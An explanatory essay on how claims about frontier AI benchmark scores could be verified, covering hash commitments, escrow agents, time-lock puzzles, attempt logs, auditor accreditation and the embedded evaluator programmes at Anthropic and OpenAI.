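| 1 March 2029 | Open the rest | The developer, or the escrow agent if the developer doesn't | Nobody, except for the weights | Files and salts that anyone can hash |

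The plan sets the opening date on the first day, because a developer that already knew its score could choose a date that suited its result. The auditor reads 31 transcripts, enough to be fairly sure of catching at least one false pass if there were ten. The commitment to the weights stays closed, since it is there to let the developer retest the same model later.

The developer could still have practised on the pool before 8 March, unless the draw used only jobs begun after that date.

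The registry only has to publish plans, refuse to alter them and list overdue commitments. The auditor needs engineers who can tell a real repair from a fake one. The escrow agent should be a separate organisation, because if the auditor also held the sealed files, thieves could steal everything from one place.

### What a hash can't compel

Binding stops the developer from revealing different tasks from the ones it committed to, but it doesn't make the developer reveal anything. On 1 March 2029 the developer could stay silent, or say that it had lost the salts or that the tasks were still confidential. Outsiders couldn't use the hash to check either explanation.

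Developers sometimes have a good reason to keep a commitment closed. Anthropic, for example, withheld the file behind one of its wolfSSL findings because the file mentioned other flaws that were still secret. Readers therefore can't assume the worst about every closed commitment, and a developer with embarrassing tasks can claim confidentiality without standing out. If confidentiality were never a good excuse, readers could make that assumption, and developers with sound tasks would open their commitments to escape suspicion.

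The registry can discourage silence by treating an unopened commitment as a failed claim, which would require the developer to withdraw the 62%. In 2014, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed a version in which the committer deposits bitcoin and gets it back only by opening the commitment on time. A deposit would have to be enormous to worry a leading AI developer, so losing the score is probably the stronger penalty.

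When the developer opens most but not all of the tasks, how the registry should count the rest depends on what the score is used for. Suppose the model passed 124 of 200 tasks and the developer withholds 12 of those passes. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 112, or 56%, which is reasonable for a score in an advertisement. But if a score of 140 would require stronger safeguards, a developer that wanted a low score would benefit from that rule. In that case the registry should count withheld tasks as passes. Withholding 16 of the failures would then raise the score from 124 to 140, and the safeguards would apply.

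If the opening date is fixed, everyone knows when to start asking for the reveal. The First Proof mathematicians set a date and kept to it, but Anthropic's deadlines for its April hashes depended on dates that the company didn't publish. Putting a calendar date in the registered plan avoids that problem, though somebody still has to act when the date passes.

### Escrow and time locks

An escrow agent is a third party that holds the files and salts and releases them on the agreed date. Software companies already use such agents to store source code for customers, who receive it if the company goes out of business. With escrow, the reveal doesn't depend on the developer, so it can go ahead even if the developer loses the salts or goes bankrupt.

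The agent should hash the files as soon as they arrive and compare the result with the published root, because the developer could otherwise deposit blank files. But an agent that can read the tasks can also leak them. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner discussed trusted agents of this kind and suggested dividing the secret among several of them. The developer could encrypt the files and split the key among five organisations, any three of which could rebuild it. The auditor would then have to check the files before the developer encrypted them.

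The developer might object the day before the reveal that the tasks are still confidential, so the contract also has to specify who would decide whether to delay. A sensible rule would allow one postponement, with a published reason, and only if the auditor agreed.

A more ambitious proposal would put a copy of the released model in escrow too. The developer would publish a hash of each version as part of the model's name and record complete transcripts of the safety tests inside an enclave. The escrow agent would release the copy on a schedule set in advance, for example once public models were ahead of it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then rerun the tests and compare the transcripts. This would tell them far more than reading the tasks, but the developer would eventually have to give away the model's weights, and somebody would have to judge when public models were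 ahead.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's other method, the *time-lock puzzle*, needs no agent. It is an encrypted file whose key takes a predictable amount of computing to find. The computer has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. If n is 7 × 11 = 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work.

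Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes, 7 and 11, and can skip the squarings. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power of 1,024. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 1,024 is 4 more than a multiple of 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use a far larger n and can need trillions of squarings.

It is hard to predict how long a time-lock puzzle will take to solve. In 1999, Rivest set one meant to last about 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. The drand network allows a more precise delay, because anyone can encrypt a file so that the value drand publishes at a chosen future time will decrypt it.

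A time lock guarantees that the file will open but not that it contains the right tasks, so the auditor would have to check the tasks before the developer sealed the file. Nobody can postpone the opening, even if a task describes a security flaw that the company still hasn't fixed. The whole text is also public in encrypted form from the start. If Valsorda's suspicions about elliptic curves extend to the pairing-based signatures that drand uses, an attacker could read every file locked this way. For company code that has to stay secret for two years, escrow is the safer choice.

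### A log of every attempt

The log in the schedule is meant to expose unreported runs. Developers have reasons to resist the obvious method, which is to publish one hash per attempt. Competitors could count the hashes to estimate how much work a developer's AI agents do, and a drop in the count at night or on weekends would suggest how much the agents depend on human staff.

One proposed solution is to publish a commitment to the entire private log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. The developer could later open a single entry, with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry was in the log and that the log had only ever been added to. That is about 1.7 million commitments a day. A two-week test needs far less precision, so the schedule has one commitment an hour.

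If a hash function failed, salted hashes of long transcripts would probably be a less valuable target than some people fear. A 32-byte hash can't contain a transcript, so even someone who could reverse the function would find countless matching files and have no way to identify the real one.

A more serious weakness is that the log contains only what the developer's software writes to it. The developer could run the benchmark on machines that aren't connected to the log, and every check on the log would still pass. To catch this, someone would have to compare the log with the developer's computing records, which outsiders can't see.

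### Who would audit the auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep access to such records under strict confidentiality. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

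Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all advanced AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Cryptographic evidence should matter most at levels 3 and 4, where an auditor can't rely on the company's account of which model ran or when.

The plan also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. Standard terms would stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor. Such a body would be well placed to oversee a registry of benchmark commitments. If a commitment was not opened by its due date, the body could count that against the auditor that had approved the score.

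A body that oversees auditors has no direct power over the developer, so the pressure to open a commitment has to come from somebody whose approval the developer wants. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, and want to clarify how insurance covers AI risks. A government buyer could refuse to consider any score whose commitment is overdue for opening, much as medical journals refuse to publish unregistered trials.

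*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. It notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. The technical obstacles it lists include the size limits and physical security of enclaves, and the slowness of zero-knowledge proofs.

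Workshop participants also wanted evidence about training, such as how much computing power a developer had used. For the 62%, the most useful evidence would show whether the developer had trained the model on the 1,000 tasks. Participants thought it would be easier to prove which version of a model is running. Developers have their own reasons to solve that problem, since such proof would reveal tampering by insiders.

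### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Two leading developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access. It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or people with bad intentions, but that it could show the material to evaluators who would publish their conclusions.

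EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team reviewed data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions and a description of what was missing, but little of the underlying data.

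METR learned something from the private report that no proof would have shown. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR could compare this with the private version, which had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A valid zero-knowledge proof that 1.97 is less than 2 would have left readers with the same impression as the public report.

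OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's unpaid six-week project and calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the project's staff and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

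Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its assessors can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

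Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The four projects focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, and none is set up to check a research-ability score like the 62%.

### What a resident adds to a proof

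A resident evaluator with enough access could check the parts of the 62% claim that the computation doesn't cover. It could compare the task pool with the company's actual engineering work to judge whether the tasks were typical. It could also search the training data for the tasks, ask engineers whether they had a better scaffold than the one used in the test, and look for unlogged runs in the computing records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that tests of a finished model miss those risks.

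But everyone else has to take the resident's word. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, and too close to Anthropic because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's willingness to contradict the August report is evidence of its independence, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

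Commitments and proofs cover less, but a reader who distrusts both METR and Anthropic can still check them. The timestamp shows that the tasks existed by a given date, and a sound proof shows that the committed weights produced the 124 passes under the committed grader. The developer can't withdraw this evidence after a disagreement.

The two also help each other. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that the team ran a benchmark four times and reported one result. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A log with hourly timestamps might let Apollo verify the four runs itself.

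Residents could also use commitments for their own work. METR could publish a salted hash of its unredacted report on the day the redacted one appears, along with a date for opening it. Readers would learn nothing extra at first, but once the secrets were no longer sensitive, they could check what Anthropic had removed and confirm that METR hadn't rewritten its conclusions in the meantime. Anthropic would have to agree to the opening date before it knew what the report would conclude.
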